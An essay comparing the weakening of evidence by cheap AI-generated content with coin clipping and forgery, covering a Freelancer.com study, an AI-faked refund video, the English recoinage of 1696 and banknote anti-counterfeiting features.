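# Keeping information reliable when synthetic content is cheap, with lessons from the history of coinage

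## The problem and the comparison with coinage

Generative AI systems turn a short instruction into text, images, audio or video at almost no cost per item. Much of the output is harmless, but it can make some familiar kinds of evidence less reliable. Employers, shopkeepers, editors and courts have long treated a careful letter or a photograph as evidence, partly because faking one took skill or time. That evidence is weaker when a machine can produce a fake quickly for someone without the skill. Coinage had a similar problem. People accepted coins on sight at face value, while others shaved metal off them or forged them. Governments responded by making better coins, passing new laws and occasionally replacing the coins in use.

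A modern example comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where workers apply for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) scored how closely each proposal for a coding job fitted the job post. Before chatbots came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of winning the job as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Better-tailored proposals came from workers who had put more effort into them, and those workers were more likely to finish the job. Economists call such a proposal a costly signal, after work by Michael Spence in 1973. A costly signal is informative because it is harder to send for people who lack the quality it indicates.

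In April 2023 the site gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that wrote their proposals for them. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied about 5.8 million applications from the months before and after the launch. The correlation between how well a proposal fitted the job and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52%. Workers used the tool for only about one proposal in six, but the correlation also fell for proposals written without it, some of which may have come from ChatGPT. Employers could not see which proposals the tool had written, and workers who still took the time to write their own benefited less from doing so. Employers relied more on the site's reputation score, a summary of past work, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. Total hiring and wages did not measurably change, so the harm in this market was to one kind of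 evidence, and perhaps to newcomers with no past work to show.

Photographs served a similar purpose for online shops. In November 2025 a customer in southern China bought eight live crabs, sent the seller pictures and videos of six dead ones the next day, and received a refund of 195 yuan ($27). *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim* (Li, 2025) reports that the seller, surnamed Gao, then noticed that the crabs' legs stuck up too stiffly, and that one video showed two males and four females while another showed three of each. Police confirmed that the footage was synthetic and detained the customer for eight days. A more careful forger might have avoided these mistakes. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed merchants and platform workers and found that refund systems often approve claims automatically,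 on the assumption that a photograph shows the goods as they are. Disproving a fake can cost a merchant more than the product is worth.

Forged evidence is far older than AI, but *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that it has become cheaper to produce, because a forger no longer needs to know how to edit video or imitate a voice and can keep trying until the result looks right to the intended victim. The crab case fits that account, since hiring a retoucher to steal $27 would not have made sense.

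### Definitions

A signal is an observable feature, such as a polished letter or a photograph, from which people infer something they cannot see directly. Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that a generative AI system has produced wholly or in large part. The US standards agency, NIST, uses a wider definition in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), which covers anything algorithms have "significantly altered", but it concentrates on AI changes that affect how people interpret the result.

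Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and what people or programs did to it. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator places in the content's pixels or choice of words so that a matching detector can find it. A label is a visible notice that AI made or altered the content. People confuse the last two terms in everyday speech. In Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026), the head of an American bedding company says that one of a customer's photographs of torn sheets carried an "artificial intelligence watermark". If he could see it with the naked eye, it functioned as a label.

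### Origin, authenticity and truth

People easily confuse three questions about a piece of content: whether a human made it, whether it is what it is presented as, and whether it is true. Variations on the crab refund show that the answers can differ. Suppose the buyer had sent a real photograph of somebody else's dead crabs. A person took the picture, but it does not show the delivery, and the complaint is false. Or suppose the crabs had arrived dead and the buyer, having thrown them out, generated a fake picture to support a true complaint. A third buyer might let healthy crabs die and then photograph them, using a real picture of the right crabs to support a false complaint. A perfect detector of AI images would flag only the honest buyer's picture.

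Content can be authentic even if a machine produced it. If a chatbot drafts a notice about holiday opening hours and a bank posts it on its own site, the notice is synthetic, but it is also what it appears to be, a notice from the bank.

Archivists distinguished authenticity from truth well before generative AI. Duranti (2002), who directed the InterPARES research project on electronic records, defined an authentic record as one that is what it purports to be and has not been tampered with. A reliable record is one that can stand for the facts it is about. *The Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* makes reliability the responsibility of the record's creator, not its preserver. A system that looks after a digital photograph from the moment of exposure can therefore protect its authenticity, but cannot make it reliable if the scene was staged.

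Documents on synthetic content are often less careful to separate these questions. The glossary in the NIST publication explains "authentic" as "not synthetic", although the main text warns that authentic content can still mislead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using 'Fuzzy Provenance' Solutions* defines provenance as whether AI or a human generated the content, which reduces a history to one yes-or-no question. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops an open standard for signed provenance records, does separate the questions, and its explainer acknowledges that provenance alone cannot show whether content is accurate. The confusion matters because people tend to assume that a tool that answers the question about human origin also answers the other two.

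### Four ways to spoil a coinage

A silver coin had a face value and a metal value, and the two could diverge unnoticed as long as people counted coins instead of weighing them. Clippers shaved silver from the edges of coins and spent the coins at full value. In 1696, clipping and forgery led the English government to replace most of the silver coins in use. A clipped coin came from the real mint and bore its stamp, but some of the silver was gone. The equivalent in information is genuine material that someone has cut down or stripped of context: a quotation without its qualifying clause, ten seconds of a long quarrel, or an old flood photograph with today's date. NIST notes that such material can appear legitimate by every technical measure and still mislead.

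Rulers also debased their own coins by reducing the precious metal in them without changing the face value. A publisher does the same when it keeps its name and layout but checks its articles less, for instance by running machine-written articles that no editor has read. Verifying an article's origin can't detect this kind of debasement, because the article does come from the publisher it names.

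Counterfeiting means passing something off as the product of another source, as with a cloned voice or a mock-up of a newspaper's front page. Fallis and Mathiesen (2019), in *Fake news is counterfeit news*, apply the word more broadly. On their definition, a story is genuine news only if it has gone through the standard process of trained reporters, fact checkers and editors. It is counterfeit if it has skipped that process and someone presents it as genuine, with the intention and propensity to deceive. A real newspaper that secretly dismissed its fact checkers could therefore counterfeit its own product. When choosing remedies, it is better to treat this case separately, as debasement by the issuer, because a digital signature can expose an impostor but can't stop a publisher from lowering its own standards.

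Genuine coins can also lose value if there are too many of them. Cui and colleagues cite a LinkedIn figure that job applications rose 45% in a year, which many people attribute largely to generative AI. In their own Freelancer.com sample, the average job drew about 51 bids. Each application may be honest, but employers have no more time to read them than before. The comparison with money is loose, because excess applications use up employers' attention rather than raising prices as excess coins do.

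Generative AI worsens some of these wrongs more than others. It makes counterfeiting and oversupply much cheaper and gives publishers a cheap substitute for reporting, but people have always been able to make a quotation misleading by cutting it. A remedy based only on whether AI made something will miss a lot of bad material and catch some that is sound.

### Dennett's "counterfeit people"

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay for *The Atlantic*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett compared counterfeit money with "counterfeit people", AI programs that pass for human online. Dennett argued that states have punished counterfeiters harshly because false money undermines the trust that society needs. AI now lets anybody make counterfeit people. His argument relies on the intentional stance, his long-standing term for the habit of predicting a thing's behaviour by crediting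 it with beliefs and desires. People do this with anything that seems to talk sensibly, and even experts find it hard to resist. Whoever controls such programs can therefore distract voters and exploit their fears, until the voters' consent means little or they stop paying attention.

Dennett wanted the law to forbid both making and "passing along" counterfeit people, much as it forbids both forging banknotes and spending forged ones. According to *Dennett on AI*, a summary on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, he also proposed a watermark modelled on the pattern that protects many banknotes, devices that warn users when they find it, "horrific penalties" for disabling it, and liability for companies whose products other people misuse.

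Most of the harms in the essay, however, don't require a convincing AI person. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, that many kinds of AI can manipulate people and threaten their freedom, whether or not they resemble persons. A feed that ranks posts by the anger they provoke can distract voters without impersonating anyone, and Gao had no reason to doubt that her customer was human. Fake people do, however, make others suspicious in ordinary conversation, where the other party might be a machine, and they let one sponsor easily simulate a crowd. Danaher grants that scale matters here, since powerful people could always recruit armies of supporters but could not control or multiply them so easily. Dennett's ban therefore makes more sense as a rule against impersonation than as a general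 defence of democracy.

Dennett recommended treating a system as a believer whenever that is useful, but he had never held that having beliefs in this sense was enough to make something a person. Some readers on Daily Nous were therefore mistaken to accuse him of inconsistency for calling such systems fakes.

Eric Schliesser, a former student of Dennett's, disputed the history. In *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), Schliesser argues that false money hurt the sovereign, who needed control of the currency for taxes and salaries, much more clearly than it hurt society. Counterfeits sometimes even helped trade when gold and silver coins were scarce. Tim Worstall commented below the post that coins of base metal destroyed confidence, while coins of proper metal struck outside the royal mint deprived the king of the profit on minting. Schliesser accepted this distinction. An accurate article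 under a false byline resembles the coin of proper metal, because it does readers little harm but takes away the named person's control over their name. Schliesser also warns that fear of deception can lead governments to overreact with surveillance that itself damages trust.

Rulers who hanged forgers also debased their own coins to pay for wars, so it is fair to ask, as Danaher does in Philosophical Disquisitions, whose position a campaign against counterfeits protects. Danaher suggests that educated professionals fear losing an advantage, because less skilled workers gained most in several early studies of AI at work. The Freelancer.com evidence partly supports this. Cui and colleagues found that workers who had previously written less tailored letters improved most with the tool, but employers then gave more weight to work histories, which even talented newcomers lack.

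### Where the comparison is weak

A coinage normally has one issuer. The mint decides which coins are genuine, and the government can recall old coins and issue new ones. Nobody has that authority over news, photographs or letters, so nobody can order them all recalled and replaced. The comparison is much closer for signals that do have an issuer, such as passports, university degrees and Freelancer.com's reputation score.

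The law also set a coin's weight and fineness, so a merchant with scales could at least weigh a suspect shilling to see whether silver was missing. No comparable instrument measures how much of an article is true, and two competent readers may disagree about whether a shortened quotation is unfair.

Information is also easier to copy than coins. Clipping a shilling removes silver from it for good, whereas cropping a video leaves the original intact, and anyone who has the original can post it again for free. But a forger needs to succeed only once, since other people can share a single fake a million times. Gresham's law, the tendency of bad money to displace good when both must pass at the same value, works partly because people hold back good coins, but keeping a copy of an accurate report doesn't take the report out of circulation.

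Finally, a shilling is worth much the same to whoever holds it, because the next person will accept it, but the value of information depends on who receives it. A report on crab prices is worth a lot to a seafood trader, who will pay to have it checked, and nothing to most other people. A false story may please a reader who wants it to be true and so won't pay to check it. A single standard for everyone, like the one a mint could set for coins, would therefore suit few of these readers.

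## Clipping, forgery and the English recoinage of 1696

By 1695 the silver coins that people in England used for wages, rent and taxes contained, on average, about half the silver they should have. The Mint had been making much better coins for more than thirty years, but the old ones were still legal and people used them for most payments. Parliament replaced the old coins in 1696, during a war with France. John Locke and Isaac Newton both joined the debate over how to do it.

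### Hammered and milled coins

William Lowndes, Secretary to the Treasury, described the two ways of making coins in *A Report Containing an Essay for the Amendment of the Silver Coins* (1695). To make a hammered coin, workers cast silver into long bars, cut the bars into square pieces with shears, and beat each piece roughly round. They then whitened the metal by heating or boiling it and struck the design with a hammer. English mints had made coins this way since at least the reign of Edward I, four centuries earlier.

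The Mint's standard required 62 shillings from each troy pound (twelve ounces) of sterling silver, which was 92.5% pure. Henry VIII had cut the purity to a third, and Elizabeth I had restored it. But the moneyers controlled weight only by the batch. Hopton Haynes, who had worked at the Mint since boyhood, explains in *Brief memoire relating to the silver and gold coins of England* (c. 1700) that they cut the right number of pieces from each pound, although one piece might be much heavier than the next. Dealers picked out the heavy coins and melted them. Because genuine coins varied so much in weight and outline, a shilling that had lost a sliver of its edge looked much like one that had left the Mint that way. Lowndes thought clipping was easy enough for a child.

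In 1662 and 1663 Charles II ordered the Mint to change to machinery, using methods that the Frenchman Pierre Blondeau had tested earlier in the century. A horse-driven mill rolled the silver to an even thickness, a cutter stamped out round blanks, and workers weighed every blank. Another machine, which the Mint kept secret, marked the edges, with lettering on the larger silver coins and fine grooves on the rest. A press then stamped the design. Anyone who shaved one of these "milled" coins also shaved off part of the edge marking, so the next person could see the damage without weighing the coin, and Lowndes believed that nobody had ever clipped one.

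Milled coins were also harder to forge. A smith could copy hammered coins with cheap tools in a small room, but the machines for making milled coins were large, expensive and hard to hide. Lowndes reckoned that forgers had made more than a thousand false hammered coins for every attempt at a milled one. As a Treasury official, he had some interest in praising the government's coins, but his reasons are convincing.

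### Why the better coin did not help

Charles II's government left the old hammered coins in use alongside the new ones. People accepted both by count, so a thin old shilling and a heavy new one bought the same goods. The new one was worth more as metal, so people spent the old coins and hoarded, melted or exported the new ones.

Haynes tried to measure the loss in *An Account of the Debaseing the Hammerd Silver Mony by Clipping*, one of several Mint documents on Oxford University's Newton and the Mint website. The Mint struck about £3.7 million in milled silver between 1663 and 1696. Only about a third of it remained after the recoinage, and much of that had been hoarded during the crisis. Lowndes found that large payments to the Exchequer, the office that received the king's revenue, contained no more than ten shillings of milled coin in every hundred pounds.

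Melting coin was a crime, but Haynes says it could earn 7% to 10% in a few hours. A law of 1695 tried to stop melted coin from leaving the country by requiring exporters to bring silver bars to London's Guildhall to be marked. Somebody also had to swear that the metal had not come from English coin. This was an early provenance record, but goldsmiths soon found a way round it. The master melted coins into small bars and his servant melted those into large ones, so the servant could swear that he had put no coins in the pot.

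Forgers mostly kept copying the hammered coins, since people still accepted them. Haynes suspected seal engravers, goldsmiths, watchmakers and gunsmiths, some of whose work was better than the Mint's. Most forgeries were silver mixed with copper, but a few were pewter with a silver wash, or iron or copper with a silver coating. For a time some people preferred small clipped coins to bigger ones, because they assumed nobody would bother to clip base metal. So forgers began to clip their forgeries, and did it well enough to fool people with good judgement.

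Old Currency Exchange's *Monetary Crisis (1690's) & William III's Great Re-coinage of 1696*, an article on a coin collectors' site, adds that forgers also copied milled coins, by casting them in moulds or striking them with false dies. It puts forgeries at about 10% of the currency by 1696, but gives no source. Haynes had a measurement from the recoinage, when the Exchequer melted 805,713 pounds of clipped silver and got the equivalent of 790,860 pounds of sterling, a shortfall of 1.8%. If the typical forgery was one-third copper, a proportion Haynes mentions, forgeries made up about 5.5% of that silver by weight. Nobody counted the forgeries in ordinary trade. Their share there was probably higher, and 10% is possible, since tax collectors could refuse obvious base metal, and some forgers used good silver from clippings, which a test of purity would not catch.

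Haynes was puzzled that people accepted clipped and forged coins every day when their contracts specified "good and lawful" money. He compared them to a landlord who is owed a thousand bushels of wheat and lets the tenant shrink the bushel and mix in rye. Locke had a good explanation. A farmer took a half-weight shilling for his corn because the Exchequer would accept it at face value for his taxes.

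### The state of the silver in 1695

The Exchequer had been weighing its bags of coin for some years. Lowndes used its figures for 572 bags received in May, June and July 1695, each holding coins with a face value of £100. The bags should have weighed 221,419 ounces but weighed 113,771, so nearly 49% of the silver was missing. The figures came from only one teller's books, but Lowndes thought the coins in general circulation were even lighter, because people paid the Exchequer in the better clipped coins and used the worst to pay each other.

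The decline had been recent and fast. Haynes dates the first noticeable clipping to just after 1672 and the worst to the years from 1686. The economist Richard Kleer reports in *Reappraising Locke's case against "raising the coin"* (2001) that the average bag was 16% short when the war began in 1689.

Nobody knew how much silver money there was. Lowndes guessed that a third of the Mint's output since Elizabeth had survived, which gave a total of £5.6 million at face value. He supposed that £4 million of this was clipped and that most of the rest was in hoards. Haynes later preferred a total of over £9 million, but both estimates are less reliable than the weighings.

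Clipped coins had circulated for years without a general crisis. Kleer dates the panic to the months after November 1694, when Parliament met amid rumours that it would soon cancel clipped money. People who feared being left holding it wanted guineas, gold coins with milled edges that had kept their full weight. The price of a guinea rose from 22 shillings to about 30 by the following June. Merchants could then buy gold abroad, have the Mint coin it into guineas free of charge, spend the guineas at 30 shillings and ship out silver to buy more gold. Kleer calculates that a round trip could return up to 24% if gold prices on the Continent stayed normal. Silver bullion, usually about 5s. 3d. an ounce, reached 6s. 5d.

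Everyday trade suffered as well. Buyers and sellers had to agree on what the money was worth before they could agree on a price, and Lowndes reported quarrels over coins in markets and shops throughout the country. Landlords did not know what to accept for rent. "No body knew what to trust to," Haynes wrote. Tax receipts fell behind while the king had an army to pay in Flanders.

### Lowndes, Newton and Locke

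According to *Recoinage Theories*, an essay on the Newton and the Mint site, everyone consulted except Gilbert Heathcote of the new Bank of England agreed that the clipped coins had to be withdrawn. They disagreed about how much silver a shilling should contain afterwards.

Lowndes wanted to keep the coins at their old size and purity but raise their face value by a quarter, so that a crown, then worth five shillings, would pass for 6s. 3d. A debt could then be paid with a fifth less silver. His main argument was that if Parliament issued new coins at the old value, people would melt them as they had melted the milled ones. An ounce of silver fetched 6s. 5d. in the market and only 5s. 2d. as coin, and he said that people had always melted coins when the metal was worth more than the money. Raising the face value would also tempt hoarders to spend their heavy coins and encourage people to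 bring silver to the Mint. It would make the recoinage cheaper too, because £4 million in half-weight coins would yield £2.5 million in new money instead of £2 million. Lowndes said creditors would not suffer, because five shillings of his new money would contain far more silver than the clipped five shillings they were then accepting.

Newton, whom the government also consulted, largely agreed, but proposed making new coins a fifth lighter instead of changing the value of a crown. Good coins already in use would pass for 25% more. He would have withdrawn the clipped ones in stages, by denomination and age. He expected prices to rise and suggested that a wartime board control them through London's trade guilds. He also saw that landlords, lenders and people on fixed incomes would lose, and seems to have regarded their losses as necessary to protect trade.

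Locke answered Lowndes in *Further Considerations Concerning Raising the Value of Money* (1695). He argued that people valued everything else in silver, so an ounce of it could never be worth an ounce and a quarter. In his view, bullion appeared to cost 6s. 5d. an ounce only because buyers were paying in clipped shillings and sellers wanted more of them. The price would drop back once people paid in full-weight coin. He argued that raising the face value of the same silver would create no wealth, and that if it could, there would be no reason to stop at 25%. It would deprive landlords and lenders of a fifth of what they were owed and reward the bankers who had been hoarding heavy coins. Locke wanted the king to order that clipped coins pass by weight immediately. Their owners would then bring them to the Mint in their own time, without compensation, rather than in a mass recoinage. He expected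 most of the loss to fall on bankers, and thought they deserved it.

Much of this dispute depends on why bullion had become so expensive. If silver was really scarce, as Lowndes said, new coins at the old standard would vanish, but if bad coin had raised the price, scarcity would not drive them out. Kleer points out gaps in Locke's account. The coins had lost half their silver while bullion had risen by only about a quarter, and clipping had gone on for years before the price moved. Kleer thinks the rush into guineas explains the timing better. But Locke's prediction was right. In July 1696, with clipped coin no longer passing at face value, silver bullion was back to 5s. 2d. and the guinea to 22 shillings, though Parliament had helped lower the guinea's price.

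Lowndes may not have believed his own case. In January 1695 he had privately reviewed a very similar scheme and objected that it would hurt landlords, the king's revenue and anyone buying imports. Kleer suspects that the Treasury used the published report to win votes it needed from members of Parliament with ties to bankers.

Parliament kept the old standard, as Locke wished, but ordered a general recoinage and put much of the loss on the public, as Lowndes had recommended.

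### How the recoinage worked

In January 1696 Parliament passed *An Act for remedying the Ill State of the Coin*. Until 4 May, tax collectors had to accept clipped silver at its full face value, even if its purity was below standard, unless it was obviously copper or plated base metal. The Exchequer had to accept it until 24 June, for loans to the government and other payments. These terms were more generous than those of a royal proclamation the previous December, according to the World Gold Council's edition of the Act.

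At the Exchequer, officials counted and weighed the clipped coins and entered both figures in a book that anyone concerned could inspect free of charge. They then melted the coins and sent the silver to the Mint, which turned it into milled money at the old weight and fineness. The public had to make good the difference between the old face value and the new. The Mint had to make at least 40% of the silver, by weight, into shillings and 10% into sixpences.

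Hammered coins that were still whole could stay in use temporarily, but only if their owners punched a hole through the middle by 10 February. The hole was meant to make any coin clipped afterwards visibly illegal, because anyone who offered or accepted a punched coin with a trimmed edge forfeited its face value to the poor of the parish. It did not prove that a coin was full weight, since anyone could punch it.

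The Exchequer accepted clipped coin at face value until the deadline, so a person could shave a coin once more and still get full credit for it. Lowndes had warned about this and proposed paying by weight instead, at eight shillings an ounce. Clippings sold for only about 6s. 5d. an ounce, so nobody would have gained by cutting off more. In a letter of February 1696, Locke predicted that criminals would melt the new coins, make false clipped ones from the silver, and bring these back to the Exchequer. With half-weight coins accepted at full value, they would have nearly doubled their money each time. How often this happened is unknown, but the incentive lasted for months.

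After the May deadline, under a proclamation of 10 June, tax collectors had to accept hammered silver at 5s. 8d. an ounce, a little above the Mint's rate of 5s. 2d. From 1 December, under the *Coinage (No. 2) Act 1696*, hammered coins could pass only by weight. Parliament also encouraged people to bring household silver to the Mint for melting by offering free testing of their plate under *An Act to incourage the bringing Plate into the Mint*.

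The main Mint was in the Tower of London, and opponents of the government spread a rumour that the king meant to collect the nation's money there and ship it to his armies. Towns petitioned for their own mints. *The Other English Mints*, also on the Newton and the Mint site, quotes petitioners from Leicester who said that wool masters could no longer keep the poor in work. The government chose Bristol, Chester, Exeter, Norwich and York for the new mints. They were expensive and hard to supervise, and the London moneyers refused to train anyone to work in them. Newton, who became Warden of the Mint in March 1696, had their clerks send in records of silver received, wasted and coined. The five mints produced a quarter of the £6.8 million that the recoinage yielded by the end of 1699, according to *The Great Recoinage* on the same site.

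### The shortage of coin

The new money came much too slowly. By May 1696, when most of the country's silver stopped passing at face value, the Mint had replaced only a small part of it. The fall in the guinea made the shortage worse by taking more than a quarter off the value of the gold coins that people had been using instead. Kleer cites an index of London prices for non-agricultural goods that fell from 113.8 in April to 104 in June. Part of that drop came from the end of the panic in which people had been buying goods to get rid of doubtful money.

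The coin shortage also hit the Bank of England, founded in 1694. In early May, holders of its notes, including goldsmith-bankers who disliked their new competitor, demanded more coin than it had. The Bank stopped paying its notes in full, and they traded below face value for months. The government also struggled to borrow. King William had pressed for a cheaper guinea so that taxes paid in gold would buy more abroad. By June he admitted to one of his ministers, "I now see, too late, that I was in the wrong," as a plan for a second national bank was failing for lack of subscribers.

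To cover the gap before new coins were ready, Lowndes had proposed giving anyone who handed in clipped coins a numbered bill that earned 5% interest and could pass from hand to hand. The Act contained no similar provision. Lowndes also wanted nine country mints, but the government opened five. Relief came when these mints began paying out new coin for old silver. Haynes wrote in *Of the five Country Mints* that an early supply of about £262,000 "putt a little life into business" and prevented serious disorder.

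A higher face value would have reduced the shortage but not ended it. By Lowndes's estimates, restoring the old standard would have cut £5.6 million of silver money to £3.6 million, a fall of 36%. His plan would have left £4.5 million, a fall of 20%. The mints eventually struck £6.8 million, which suggests that the country had more silver than he thought, including plate and imported bullion, and that much of the hardship of 1696 came from the speed of the change.

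### Newton and the forgers

Newton spent over a decade pursuing forgers. *The Mint: A Brief Introduction*, on the Newton and the Mint site, describes how he used a network of informers, obtained confessions through threats and bribes, and visited Newgate prison. He sometimes bought clothes for his witnesses so that juries would find them respectable. Parliament helped by making more coining offences treason or felony in the *Coin Act 1696*.

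Isaac Newton's best-known opponent, William Chaloner, was a forger and a self-appointed adviser on coin security. Chaloner proposed a grooved edge that he said would defeat forgers, and cut one into some tin blanks as a demonstration. According to notes published by The Newton Project, he hoped to become supervisor of the Mint and publicly accused its officers of incompetence. Newton told members of the committee considering the proposal that grooving would be slow and expensive. He later gathered the evidence that led to Chaloner's hanging in 1699.

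It is hard to tell how much forgery the prosecutions prevented, because the recoinage was withdrawing the easiest coins to copy during the same years. That would have put many small forgers out of business even if none had been hanged.

### Who bore the loss

Most of the loss fell on taxpayers. The Exchequer melted 805,713 pounds by weight of clipped silver under the first Act. If those coins were as light as the ones in Lowndes's bags, they had a face value of about £4.9 million but yielded only £2.45 million in new coin, so the public lost around £2.4 million, before the cost of minting. That year the government hoped to borrow a similar amount, £2.5 million, through the second national bank, over a third of everything the Commons meant to raise. To cover the loss, Parliament created a tax on houses, charged partly by the number of windows. The window tax lasted until 1851.

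People who missed the deadlines bore the rest of the loss themselves. Clipped coin with a face value of £100 typically weighed about 199 ounces. Tax collectors accepted it at face value in April, but people who handed it in during the summer received about £56, at 5s. 8d. an ounce.

The Act gave no general right to exchange clipped money for new at face value. People could hand it in at face value only as tax payments or loans to the Exchequer. Merchants and bankers could do both, and could lend half-weight shillings in June with the prospect of repayment in full-weight ones. A labourer with a few clipped shillings and no tax to pay had to find somebody who would take them in time. Locke's friends suspected goldsmiths and tax officials, who handled large amounts of coin, of arranging matters for their own profit. Edmund Bohun, a contemporary, complained that the whole nation had been sacrificed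 to the "moneyed men" who had caused the trouble.

### The outflow of silver and the verdicts

By 1698 the Mint was striking little silver, and full-weight coins were again going abroad as metal. The likely reason, based on Kleer's figures, is that silver was worth more abroad. With the guinea at 22 shillings, gold was worth about 16 times its weight in silver in London, but normally about 15 times in Amsterdam. Even after freight and insurance, a merchant could make 2% or 3% by sending silver out and bringing gold back. England moved towards a gold standard in 1717 but waited until 1816 to reduce the silver in its coins enough to keep them in circulation.

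Lowndes had therefore been right that new coins at the old standard would be exported, though the high bullion price he cited did not last. His plan might have kept the new coins in England. He expected the guinea to settle at about 25 shillings. At that rate, and with the face value of silver raised by a quarter, gold in London would have been worth about 14.5 times its weight in silver, too little to make exporting silver profitable. Lowering the guinea's price far enough would have had the same effect without any change to the shilling.

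Historians have mostly been hard on the recoinage. John Craig, a twentieth-century Deputy Master of the Mint who wrote several histories of the Mint, called the recoinage "a social crime". Many economists have blamed Locke for the slump of 1696, arguing that prices had already risen and he forced them down again. Kleer disputes that there had been a long inflation for Parliament to accept or reverse. In September 1695, when Lowndes was writing, non-agricultural prices were less than one point above their level of January 1694, and farm prices were almost 14 points below it. But Kleer thinks Locke was too optimistic about the politics and the government's finances.

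Stefan Eich defends the decision on different grounds, summarised in *Recoinage Theories*. He argues that Parliament gave people something stable to rely on when international trade seemed frightening and hard to understand, by insisting that silver was silver whatever markets or politicians preferred. This is a reasonable defence of keeping the old standard for contracts and public debt, since lenders had reason to fear that a government that reduced the shilling's silver content once would do it again. It is less persuasive about the coins themselves, which kept their silver content but were then taken abroad.

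Craig's charge is strongest against how Parliament handled the exchange. Parliament set short deadlines and gave full value only to people with taxes to pay or money to lend. These choices were separate from the silver content of a shilling, and Parliament could have kept Locke's standard while adopting Lowndes's exchange offices and interest-bearing bills. Locke doesn't deserve all the blame for the hardship, because he had argued against calling in the coins all at once, but his own plan would have paid nothing to a labourer left holding clipped shillings.

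## Banknote security and the cost of checking

A banknote is worth almost nothing as paper or plastic, so nobody gains by clipping it the way people clipped silver coins. But a forger can spend a good copy at full value until somebody notices. Central banks therefore put many security features on each note for different people and machines to check. Forgery is now rare, although most people hardly look at their money.

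### Layers of protection

The banknote industry grades security features by who can check them, using a scheme that the European Central Bank created. Reconnaissance's *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features* explains the grades. Anyone can check a level 1 feature, such as a hologram, with the naked eye. Level 2 features, such as fibres that glow under ultraviolet light, need a lamp or another device. Level 3 features are usually rare chemicals that only the sensors in high-speed sorting machines can identify, and level 4 refers to forensic examination. According to Keesing Technologies, central banks keep level 3 features to themselves, and private note-sorting companies have to rely on level 2. A forger who has copied everything a shop can check may still not know what the central bank's machines measure.

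The Dutch central bank used to think that three security features were enough for each group of users. If a forger had one chance in 1,000 of reproducing each feature well, and the features were independent, the chance of getting all three right would be one in a billion. But a forger with a better printing press will improve several features at once, so the real chance is higher. Features also protect a note only if somebody looks for them. According to *Banknote design for retailers and public* (de Heij, 2010), a study from the same bank, the first euro notes had more than 30 features by the ECB's count, but Dutch people could recall only two or three on average.

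Shops are the best place to catch a fake, because a retailer receives about 120 notes a day and a private person only one or two. But retailers want a check to take less than two seconds, and they don't want to argue with customers. The National Academies' *Innovative Counterfeit-Deterrent Features*, a chapter of a report on future US banknotes, points out that a cashier cannot politely show suspicion of a customer. In 2009, 40% of Dutch retailers used no device to check notes. Retailers had little reason to use one, since fakes cost them about €2 million a year, compared with about €325 million for shoplifting.

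Ultraviolet lamps were the most popular device, but many cashiers misread the results. Forgers bought fluorescent ink and used it to print notes that glowed more brightly than real ones, and some cashiers took the extra brightness as a sign of quality. Since 2006 the Dutch central bank has advised shops not to rely on the lamps. De Heij prefers machines that only accept or reject a note, partly because a cashier can then blame the machine.

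### Copiers that refuse banknotes

Some security features help prevent fakes from being made. Since about 1996, many banknotes have carried a repeated pattern of five small circles, and some colour copiers stop when they detect it. Central banks did not announce the pattern. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found it in 2002 by experimenting with a copier that would not copy euro notes. He named it the EURion constellation because it resembled Orion. Designers often disguise the circles, such as by making them the heads of musical notes on one British £20 note.

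Image software uses a different system. The Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) announced the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which 27 central banks had developed to stop personal computers and scanners from capturing or reproducing protected notes. According to Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*, the note's artwork contains a hidden digital watermark made by the American company Digimarc. When a program detects the watermark, it stops and refers the user to a website about the rules for reproducing money. Digimarc's contract runs to the end of 2029.

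Manufacturers adopted the system voluntarily. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reports that the central banks asked Adobe not to publicise the detection code in its software. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the banks' own Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, says that the system does not track what people do with their computers.

This safeguard doesn't depend on the public's attention, which is why it appeals to Dennett as a model for marking "counterfeit people". AI watermarks rely on the same idea, but banknotes are an unusually easy case because the issuer controls every original and few people have an honest reason to print a realistic copy. Even so, Murdoch found in *Software detection of banknote images* (2006) that some minor changes to an image stopped the software from recognising it. Forgers can also avoid copiers and image software.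 About 80% of the fakes found in the Netherlands in 2009 came from offset printing, a commercial method that uses plates. The safeguard is therefore most useful against casual forgers with ordinary office equipment.

### How common fakes are

In 2025 about 200,000 fake Bank of England notes, with a face value of £4 million, were taken out of circulation. That was just under 41 per million genuine notes, according to the Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes*. Bira (2026), a British retailers' association, reports that the number had more than doubled since 2024, when it was 99,000, the lowest in over 30 years. The rate was still far below the 298 per million that Britain reached in 2008. The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports 444,000 fake euro notes, 20% fewer than the year before, or 14 per million genuine notes.

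These rates divide the fakes found in a year by all genuine notes, including those that people are hoarding. They leave out undetected fakes. A 2010 ECB analysis found that people were hoarding about two thirds of all euro notes by value. Fakes may therefore be more common among the notes that people spend.

The Bank of England finds most fakes when banks and cash companies sort notes by machine, often after the fake has been used only once. It also sets minimum standards for testing the machines that dispense cash. Making a fake note, or knowingly spending one, can bring up to ten years in prison. Having a single issuer also helps, because the Bank decides what a genuine note looks like and when to replace it.

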